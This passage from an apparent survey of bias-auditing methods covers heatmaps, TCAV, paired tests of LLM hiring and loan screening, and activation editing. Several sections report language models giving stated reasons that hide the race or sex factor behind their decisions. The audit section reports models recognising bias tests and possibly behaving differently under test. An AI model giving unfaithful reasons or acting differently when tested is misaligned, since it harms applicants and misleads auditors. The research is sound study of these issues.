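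The heatmaps showed that the model was using people's faces and hairstyles. It had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers report that 78% of the search engine's doctor images showed men and 93% of its nurse images showed women. On images like those, a rule based only on gender would be right about 85% of the time, so it is not surprising that the model learned one. The researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the model. The new model scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

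The doctor-and-nurse example persuaded many people that heatmaps can detect bias. It illustrates debugging well, but it is weak evidence for that claim. Only the count of men and women in the training images measured the problem, and counting them doesn't require a heatmap. The example also doesn't show what heatmaps from an unbiased doctor-and-nurse model look like. If those also highlight faces, a highlighted face is not much of a sign of bias.

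### How TCAV scores a concept

The viewer of a heatmap has to decide what the bright region means. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) instead have the auditor name a concept first. Their method, TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), has four steps.

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as photographs of women, and a set of other pictures for contrast.
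2. Run both sets through the model and record the internal values f(x) that each picture x produces at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of values. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, points from "not the concept" towards the concept.
4. Take pictures of the class under investigation, such as nurses, and check whether the model's score for that class rises when the internal values move slightly in direction v.

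If h is the part of the model that turns the internal values into a score for class k, the sensitivity of picture x to the concept is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this is positive:

TCAV = (number of x in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in class k)

If moving towards "woman" raises the nurse score for 170 of 200 pictures of nurses, the TCAV score is 85%. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a model that relies slightly on gender in every picture can get the same score as one that relies on little else. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for the size of the effect.

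Any two sets of pictures will produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different contrast pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 50%. An auditor can also train one concept directly against another, such as women against men.

TCAV tests on two widely used image networks showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had been trained to recognise gender or race. The tests also confirmed an earlier finding that one network associated ping-pong balls with a particular race.

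Kim and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture, and varied how often the word was right. They then removed the words and measured accuracy again to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the word. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from the same networks identified the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Those heatmaps came from two methods that score individual pixels, not from Grad-CAM, so the result is only indirect evidence against the doctor and nurse experiment.

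### Models with a known amount of bias

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, compared five doctor-and-nurse models that differed only in the gender mix of their training data. The mix ranged from all male doctors and all female nurses to the reverse. They collected 200 pictures for each combination of profession, gender and skin colour. For each model, they examined 200 Grad-CAM heatmaps by eye and counted those that fell on the face, head, hair or gendered headwear. They classed a hijab as gendered but not a surgical cap.

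The table gives their results. The real gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women in the same profession, averaged over the two professions. The TCAV gap is the difference between the scores for "man" and "woman", averaged in the same way. Both are in percentage points.

| Men among doctors, and women among nurses, in training | Accuracy on the same mix | Accuracy over all groups equally | Real gap | Heatmaps on gendered features | TCAV gap |
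|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 19.4 | 38 of 200 | 44.0 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 76.6% | 3.7 | 40 of 200 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 2.0 | 32 of 200 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.4% | 9.2 | 36 of 200 | 32.5 |
| 0% | 86.0% | 73.0% | 25.9 | 38 of 200 | 34.5 |

The balanced model's reported gap of 2.0 may be a misprint, because the calculation that reproduces the other four gaps gives 4.0. Either way, its gap is the smallest or nearly the smallest.

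On test pictures with the same mix as the training data, the first model looks slightly better than the balanced one. Only the test that weights all groups equally shows that it is much worse. The heatmaps fell on gendered features in 38 cases for the most stereotyped model and 32 for the balanced one, a difference that could easily be chance (z is about 0.8). The highest count, 40, came from a model with a real gap of only 3.7 points. The balanced model was the fairest of the five, but an auditor who saw its 32 heatmaps on faces and hair could still conclude that it was biased.

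The heatmaps contained some useful information. When the stereotyped model's heatmap fell on a female doctor's face or hair, its answer was wrong in 7 of 8 cases, compared with 1 of 6 for the balanced model. For male nurses, the figures were 8 of 11 and 3 of 8. Tong and Kagal turned this into a measure that roughly followed the real accuracy gap between men and women. But an auditor needs to know each person's gender and real profession to calculate it, and could more easily use that information to compare accuracy for men and women directly.

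TCAV separated the balanced model from the other four much more clearly, but it didn't rank those four correctly by their real gaps. The model with a real gap of 3.7 points had a larger TCAV gap than the one with a real gap of 25.9 points, as one might expect from a score that ignores the size of each effect.

The TCAV figures are also odd. Tong and Kagal trained each gender's direction using pictures of the other gender for contrast, so the two directions should be near opposites. If a picture's score rises along one, it should fall along the other, so the two TCAV scores for a class should add up to about 100%. For doctors in the balanced model, they were 89% and 82%. Perhaps the software worked slightly differently than described. The table is therefore better evidence about Grad-CAM than about TCAV.

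The concept pictures were also hard to choose. A standard collection of face portraits worked badly because the pictures of doctors and nurses showed more of the body. The replacements, from an image search, showed mostly white people. In a second experiment, with basketball and volleyball players, this raised the scores for volleyball because the "gender" concepts were partly measuring race.

In principle, an auditor can look for several biases in the same heatmap, but a strong bias can obscure a weaker one. Tong and Kagal found this with a basketball model that favoured both men and red jerseys. Most of the heatmaps highlighted the jersey and shorts, which correctly reflected the stronger bias but made the effect of gender hard to estimate. Tong and Kagal concluded that checking heatmaps takes about as much work as labelling the pictures by gender and gives an auditor less information.

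Later work such as *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) averages heatmaps instead of judging them one by one. The paper examines a classifier trained to label celebrity photographs "attractive", and averages the Grad-CAM maps of the 64 highest-scoring pictures in each group. The average map is brightest around the nose and mouth for young women, and around the upper forehead for older men. The maps show where the model's evidence lay, but on their own they are not enough to establish a double standard. Accuracy was highest for older men, at 92%, but their average precision, which measures how well the model ranks "attractive" faces above the rest, was 0.40, against 0.95 for young women. If few people in a group have the positive label, a model can get high accuracy for that group by rejecting nearly everyone. Average precision also tends to be lower for such groups, so neither figure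 is a clean comparison.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) tests whether feedback on a model's explanations can reduce bias. Women made up 53.8% of the misclassified people before correction and 52.0% after one of the better corrections. The improvement is small, and the study used simulated users and a single dataset.

### Cues that nobody has mentioned

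Tong and Kagal knew they were looking for gender, but an auditor may not know which cue to suspect, especially if it is a proxy. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting false cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, and each appeared only in training images of one class. The researchers counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

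They tried three kinds of explanation: heatmaps from four pixel-based methods, TCAV, and a method that lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction. Heatmaps of the faulty models highlighted a visible tag. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, but heatmaps of the normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Tong and Kagal had the same problem with their balanced model. TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes, provided the auditor tested for them by name. Both methods were poor at detecting the blur.

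Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible false cues.

| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
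| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Judging by median ratings, explanations without a warning made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but no group clearly rejected it. When people were also given a warning, only the TCAV group clearly rejected the model.

Auditors already know to check for gender and skin colour, like the participants who had a warning, so TCAV looks like the better choice for those. They wouldn't think to check for a hospital's wall colour or a brand of camera that happens to go with one group of patients. The experiment gives little reason to trust any of the three to reveal cues like that.

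Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity scores Adebayo and colleagues had used to measure success are hard to interpret. In one check, a "heatmap" of pure noise scored 0.965, while a perfect one scored 1.000. Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested how well it could sort explanations from the remaining 60 models into the two kinds, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

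It was right for 72% to 83% of heatmaps on simple drawings of flat shapes, depending on the cue, and for 99% to 100% on pictures of three-dimensional shapes. It succeeded even with pictures that did not contain the cue and came from an unrelated class, where a person could see nothing wrong in the heatmap. Lists of influential training images scored from 68% to 89% across the two datasets, and a concept method other than TCAV scored from 57% to 74%.

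So explanations often contain the information, but people cannot see it. This qualifies the earlier result but does little to help an auditor, because the second classifier was trained using 70 models with exactly the fault it was meant to detect. An auditor who could build those models would already know the cue. It is also not yet clear whether the result carries over from coloured shapes to photographs of people. Cardozo and colleagues treat the result as a reason to develop methods that can extract the hidden information.

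### Tools that describe the bias in words

Newer tools try to find the cue without making people guess it or inspect heatmaps. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classifier alone, without its training pictures. The program searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures the classifier scores highly for a chosen class. A language model captions 50 of these pictures, then uses the captions to write a report on what the classifier seems to respond to, including possible biases. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

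They tried it on two classifiers that sorted faces into people in their twenties and people in their fifties. One was trained on balanced data, and the other on data in which men were over-represented among the young and women among the old. A hundred people rated the reports for accuracy and clarity, giving them an average of 4.0 on a five-point scale. The reports also closely resembled ones that the same language model wrote from the real training pictures.

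These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the raters already knew which biases the training data had and could have approved a report for matching what they had read. Reports on the balanced classifier got 3.9, only slightly less than the 4.1 to 4.2 for the biased one. Both sets of reports may have been accurate, but the ratings do not show that someone who did not know the biases could have told the two classifiers apart. A further check is more convincing. Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent cue in each report to the image generator's instructions, and the classifier gave the new pictures higher scores, so the reports were describing something it responded to.

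DEXTER's words can also help repair a model. In a set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men, and an ordinary hair-colour classifier was right only 47.7% of the time for the group it served worst. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to find such groups and retrained the classifier with more attention to them. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 91.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% with ordinary training to 91.7%.

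In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automate something closer to a paired test. A language model proposes a cue the classifier might rely on, such as "the apron must be on a woman", then generates or edits pictures with and without that cue and compares the classifier's scores. If the scores do not fit the proposal, the model revises it and tests again, for up to ten rounds.

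To measure success, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted preferences. For example, some gave aprons a full score only when women wore them, and others only when men did. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better after each round of revision, and better than three simpler methods did. They were less accurate for models that reversed a stereotype. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's learned associations narrowed its guesses, which would be a problem in a tool meant to find bias. Weaker preferences were also harder to describe. When a classifier accepted either of two cues, the agent found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far behind the best models, so the agent may well do better with a newer one.

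### When the test pictures are biased too

Tong and Kagal's advice was to label the pictures and compare results for men and women. That works well if the pictures differ only in gender, but ordinary photographs of men and women usually differ in other ways too. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four image collections that researchers use to measure gender bias in models that handle both images and text. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in a picture could identify the person's gender 71% to 81% of the time.

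They then altered the pictures in ways that left the person's gender recognisable, and measured the bias again. The bias score was the difference between men and women in how often a model answered yes to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. Slightly blurring the background changed one model's score by 166% on one collection of pictures. Hiding some objects moved another model from least biased to second most biased in a ranking. Changing the brightness, which has little to do with gender in these pictures, had little effect.

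The percentages exaggerate the changes somewhat, because many of the original gaps were small. A gap that grows from 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points counts as a change of 167%. Hirota and colleagues' conclusion that the usual scores often reflect a response to backgrounds and objects rather than gender bias seems too strong. If a model rates women lower because photographs of women more often show kitchens, it will still rate women lower on ordinary photographs. The kitchen is a proxy, much like a postcode in a loan application. But the distinction matters for fixing the model, since removing its response to faces would leave the kitchen effect in place. Hirota and colleagues suggest reporting each bias score together with how much it shifts when the background and objects change.

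*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) is similarly careful about measurements inside the model. It estimates how "female" or "male" a model's internal response to a picture is by finding the most similar responses in a reference collection labelled by gender. To check this method, the researchers shuffled the gender labels, and the signal collapsed, as it should if the measurement depends on gender. They also trained a separate linear classifier on the internal values. On pictures that did not reveal the person's gender, its estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with those from the first method. The two methods measure some of the same thing, but they would often disagree about a single picture.

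## Auditing language models through stated reasons and internal features

A language model that screens job applications can write out its reasons, called a chain of thought, before it gives a decision. This text is easy to read, but it can leave out bias that affected the decision. In tests, models have changed their decisions when only an applicant's race, sex or religion changed, while giving reasons about debt or experience. Auditors can catch this with paired tests, which compare a model's decisions on applications that differ only in one such trait. Researchers with access to a model's internal values can also try to remove the information behind the bias.

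### Decisions that change without a stated reason

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a six-step program that searches for details that affect a model's decisions but rarely appear among its stated reasons. The auditor does not have to name them in advance.

1. Sort the applications into ten groups with similar content and take three from each.
2. Show these 30 applications to a language model, which suggests details that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion or a formal writing style. This model never sees the audited model's answers.
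3. Write instructions for adding each detail to an application and for removing it. Another language model screens out details whose edits change something else as well.
4. Run the audited model on unedited applications, and drop any detail that it gives as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
5. Run two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without, starting with 20 applications per group and doubling the number at each stage. Count the decisions that flip in each direction.
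6. Report the detail if flips in one direction significantly outnumber flips in the other, and if the model cites the detail in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

The program corrects for testing multiple details by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of details it tests. It also stops early when a result is already clear or has almost no chance of becoming significant, which saves about a third of the queries.

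Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models judged 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows how many models had each kind of unstated bias.

| Task | Favoured women | Favoured ethnic or racial minorities | Other details that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
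| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Spanish (1 model) |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | Good English (3), formal style (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admission | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. These figures are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates because they had to pass a strict statistical test. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because the test discards borderline results, but that mainly reduces the number of biases found.

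In one loan application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the income as a sign of possible fraud and refused the loan. When it described the same janitor as African American, the model called the income "a strong income level" and approved the loan. An auditor who saw only one version might find the model's argument convincing.

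Claude Sonnet 4 also approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. That low percentage probably overstates how often religion influenced a decision without being cited. The models' answers were partly random, so a decision could flip even between two identical applications, and religion would not be a reason for such a flip. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. The model cited religion in about 43 of them. Even if all 43 were among the 90 or so extra flips in favour of the minority religion, the model would still have failed to cite religion in about half of those extra flips.

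A model that mentions race openly is not necessarily fairer. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related detail in 6% of its ordinary answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. In university admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour. Because the program drops details that a model often cites, it reported no unstated biases for Grok on that task, but Grok's decisions could still depend on those details.

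To test the program, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The program found 85% of the secret biases and correctly left out all the open ones. It cannot find a bias unless a person or the language model in the second step suggests it.

### Gaps that appear in realistic requests

Asking a model not to discriminate can work in a simple test but fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and told the models to ignore such traits. With a short, generic request, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2% for all four open models tested. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, gaps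 of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%.

One of the companies was Meta, whose page praises "people from all backgrounds". Karvonen and Marks suspected that such phrases caused the bias, but deleting them made little difference. For three commercial models, asking for written reasons before the decision removed the gap, but it returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

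The written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the text, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also checked Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés for which changing the name had changed the decision, and found no acknowledgment of a demographic factor.

Removing names does not solve the problem either. When Karvonen and Marks added a college alumni group to anonymised résumés, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that a language model had written to represent ethnic groups in Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies. They favoured men whose résumés suggested a Chinese or Caucasian background over women whose résumés suggested a Malay or Indian one. Asking for a rationale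 did not reliably reduce the bias, and may have increased it in some models.

### Which groups models favour

An audit that looks only for bias against women and minorities would have missed most of the gaps that Arcuschin, Karvonen and their colleagues found, and one that looks only for bias in their favour would have missed the gap in the Singapore study. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) also reports bias in both directions, from paired tests of 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose applicants with typically white names 2.12 points more often than those with typically Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had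 no clear gap for either race or gender.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence for the later models is good, but the earlier generation includes only GPT-3.5.

The change may come from post-training, in which developers train a model further on selected examples of good answers. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, studied 29 models and 177 occupations. After post-training, models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In earlier experiments, human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

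The researchers could compare ten models before and after post-training. After it, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large, and the penalty for disability was about two and a half times as large. But before post-training, these models barely responded to qualifications either, and the weight they gave to qualifications became 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Much of the increase in bias may therefore have occurred because the models started responding to the application at all. This doesn't explain why disability counted against people while being female or Black helped them. In the public training data for one model, examples that advocated equality were 40% less common for disability than for race. This is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing the data.

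The direction of bias can also depend on which decision an auditor examines. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for men, whether the prompt described the model as a regular recruiter or a senior expert. GPT-4o-mini's estimates for men were $899 higher on average. An employer who checked only interview decisions could miss a pay gap in the other direction.

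Part of this gap came from the wording of the résumés, which included words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptions for both versions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The models' written recommendations also used warmer language for women, but this mostly repeated the words in the résumés.

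### Audits of models from 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, two with publicly available weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). The models rated, accepted or ranked applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points. Ratings were 0.047 points higher for Black names on a five-point scale, which may be a small real effect or chance.

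Modern models can often tell that they are taking a bias test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked later what such requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. We can't tell from such a test whether the models were hiding a preference or had none, because the instructions allowed ties and the models also ranked the four copies equally when they differed only in a hobby.

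To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names among them. The models then described only 2% of the requests as bias tests, and still showed no significant racial gap. They ranked candidates at the top of the list 0.11 places higher on average, an effect at least as large as any measured for race. An auditor who always listed white candidates first could easily mistake this order effect for racial bias.

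The results are encouraging, but Vohra and Ravikiran used short requests, mostly with written reasoning turned off, and only 12 basic applications in each field. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding details about a real employer. The newer models might pass that test too, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not run it.

### Scores for words in hate speech detection

When a classifier reads text, an auditor can use feature attribution to score each word, as LIME and SHAP do. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether such scores identify biased predictions by models that detect hate speech. For each comment, they replaced words for one group with words for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured the change in the model's confidence:

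unfairness(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

where f is the model's confidence in its original prediction, x is the comment, and each x′ is a version about another group. They then checked whether this change was larger when the group words had larger attribution scores.

In a comparison of 16 versions of common attribution methods, occlusion was one of the best. It deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. Some methods that use gradients, as Grad-CAM does, also did well if they counted only the size of the gradient, but versions that tried to preserve its direction did much worse.

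Occlusion's success is unsurprising because deleting "Muslim" is almost the same test as replacing it. All the methods also required a list of group words, and an auditor with such a list can swap the words directly. Swapping was the better way to choose the fairest of several models, because measuring its effect on a sample of comments predicted fairness on new comments more reliably than attribution scores did, and often with less computation.

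The scores were more useful during training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on group words:

total loss = prediction loss + α × attribution to group words

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced several gaps between groups, especially in how often the model missed hate speech, usually with little loss of accuracy. Occlusion and most of the better gradient methods could still identify biased predictions in the models trained this way.

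Asking a language model to judge the predictions worked badly. Qwen3-4B, a small model, flagged only 86 of 4,000 of its own predictions as biased, and swapping the group words affected those 86 less than the rest. A larger model did better. It flagged 399 predictions, and swaps changed the confidence in those predictions by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the others. When the researchers flagged the half of the predictions that scored highest on a gradient method, the average change was 5.0 points for the flagged half and 0.1 for the other half. The best current models might be better judges than either of these.

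### Moving race and sex to a midpoint

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, as they do to compute TCAV's concept scores for images. Karvonen and Marks used such directions to remove information about race and sex as the model reads an application, in four steps at each layer.

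1. Average the activations for texts about one group, such as men, to get r₁, and for texts about the other group to get r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each number in the result by its typical spread, and scale the whole list to length one. This is the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

4. When the model reads an application, replace its activations v with

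v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The dot product v · u measures how far the activations lie along u. Suppose texts about men average 4 and texts about women average 2, so the midpoint is 3. Moving activations to the midpoint would shift a résumé at 4.5 and another at 1.2 to 3, and leave everything at right angles to u unchanged. The two résumés could still differ in experience or education, but not along the direction the model uses for sex.

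Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short synthetic texts, then applied the edit to four open models reading real résumés. The remaining gaps were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit also reduced bias based on candidates' colleges, even though the synthetic texts had signalled race in other ways. The method acts after the model has inferred race from such proxies, which deleting a race field would leave in place. It requires access to the activations, so an outside auditor who can only query the model cannot use it.

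To check for damage, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Points lost | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7 | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 76.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.8% |

Setting the values along u to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma 3 models. Even with the midpoint, the smaller one lost nearly four points on MMLU. MMLU doesn't measure whether the edited model still chooses good candidates, which is what an employer would most want to know. The résumés couldn't be used to check this, because they came with no record of who would have done the job well. In settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%, so it did not make the models much stricter or more lenient overall.

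### Removing features by hand

The midpoint method works only for traits that an auditor already suspects. An earlier method, SHIFT, lets a person look through the features a classifier uses and remove those that seem irrelevant. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it on a classifier that decided from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label every training example correctly using gender alone.

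Single values inside a network usually respond to many unrelated things, so Marks and colleagues first used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

activations ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant

Each v is a feature's direction and each f is its strength in a particular text. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as language typical of women's biographies. To find the features the classifier relied on, the researchers estimated how much its output would change if they set each one to zero, which left 67. They looked at the texts in which each feature was most active, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and removed them. Retraining the classifier afterwards on the same biased biographies was optional.

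The tests used balanced data, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% after the removal, and to 93.1% with retraining. A classifier trained on balanced data scored 93.0%.

Marks and colleagues' main results do not include accuracy on data like the original, in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. But it can be calculated from two figures they give for the balanced data: accuracy on profession, P, and how often the output matched gender, G. Let s be the accuracy for male professors and female nurses, and a the accuracy for female professors and male nurses. A correct answer matches gender for the people in s, while an incorrect one does so for the people in a. In percentages,

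P = (s + a) / 2 and G = (s + 100 − a) / 2, so s = P + G − 50

| Classifier | Profession correct (P) | Output matches gender (G) | Male professors and female nurses (s) | Female professors and male nurses (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After removal | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

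SHIFT with retraining lowered accuracy by about four points on people who fit the pattern in the training data and raised it by almost 67 points on those who did not. A test set with the same mix of people as the training data would have shown only the drop in accuracy.

This experiment used a language model with only 70 million parameters. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated it on versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Without retraining, removing features raised accuracy on balanced data only from 69.6% to 72.8% in the smaller model and from 70.8% to 77.1% in the larger one. Retraining after the removal brought accuracy to 94.2% and 96.0%. If Yin and colleagues measured G in the same way, the larger model's accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.0% to 79.9% after the removal,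 then recovered to 97.3% with retraining. The removal had apparently disrupted information about profession as well as gender.

Simpler methods did nearly as well. A linear classifier that used only a few of the internal features reached 90.5% and 95.0%. Yin and colleagues' own method, which uses a form of regression to select features, scored 95.1% and 96.9% after retraining. On the larger model, it cut the computing time before retraining from 15 minutes to under two, not counting the time a person needs to interpret the features.

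Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a version in which a program chooses the features to remove. It removed the 20 features most closely linked to gender, and the researchers then trained a modified classifier. They scored the result by how much of the accuracy gap it closed:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

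Gadgil and colleagues' best method closed 6.6% of the gap for professors and nurses, and 1.3% for architects and journalists. By the same formula, Marks and colleagues closed 86% before retraining and all of it afterwards. But Marks and colleagues removed 55 features from across the network, while Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 from a single layer, so the comparison does not show that people are better at choosing features. Gadgil and colleagues' method more likely closed so little of the gap because the classifier could still infer gender from the many features that remained.

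## What fairness costs in accuracy, and when the cost is only apparent

When an organisation makes its classifier fairer, the new model often agrees less with the organisation's records. If those records contain biased decisions, the new model may be more accurate about the people it classifies, in which case the loss of accuracy is only apparent. If the records are correct, the new model is less accurate, and the organisation has to decide whether the gain in fairness is worth the extra errors.

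### Scoring a model against biased labels

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a course, and 250 in each group are qualified. Past assessors accepted every qualified applicant in group A but rejected 100 of the qualified applicants in group B. They accepted no unqualified applicants. One model copies the assessors' decisions, and another selects every qualified applicant.

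| Model | Selected from A | Selected from B | Accuracy against the record | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the assessors | 250 | 150 | 100% | 90% |
| Selects all the qualified | 250 | 250 | 90% | 100% |

A developer who had only the record would report that fairness cost ten points of accuracy, when in fact it gained ten.

The developer can't tell from the record which is true. If the 100 rejected applicants had really been unqualified, the assessors would have left the same record, with 250 acceptances in group A and 150 in group B. A model that selected those 100 people anyway would score 90% against both the record and the truth, so the loss of accuracy would be real.

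To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to find out whether those 100 people were qualified, using evidence that does not come from the assessors. Staff could re-mark a random sample of old applications with the names removed, or the organisation could admit a few applicants at random and see how they do. Exam results for accepted applicants are less useful because they provide no direct evidence about the applicants the assessors rejected.

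### When a fairness rule makes a model more accurate

Without such evidence, researchers have to simulate the bias. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used synthetic data and the COMPAS records, treating the recorded reoffending labels as the truth. They flipped some labels to create a biased version, trained classifiers on it and tested them against both versions. The fairer classifiers sometimes did worse than an ordinary one against the biased labels, but they did better against the unbiased labels. Their lead on the unbiased labels grew as the researchers added more bias.

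This result assumes that the true label has no statistical link to the protected attribute, which Wick and colleagues call "we're all equal". They resampled the COMPAS test data to make this assumption true. When they kept the original difference between the groups, fairness reduced accuracy at first and improved it only after they had added enough label bias. They leave anyone using the result to judge whether the assumption fits the case.

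Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training on biased labels with a fairness constraint can sometimes produce the best model for the true labels. Suppose assessors rejected 150 of the 250 qualified people in group B at random. No input distinguishes those 150 from the other 100, so the simplest choice for the model is to accept all 250 or none. Accepting them all would produce 150 disagreements with the record and rejecting them all would produce 100, so ordinary training would reject everyone in group B.

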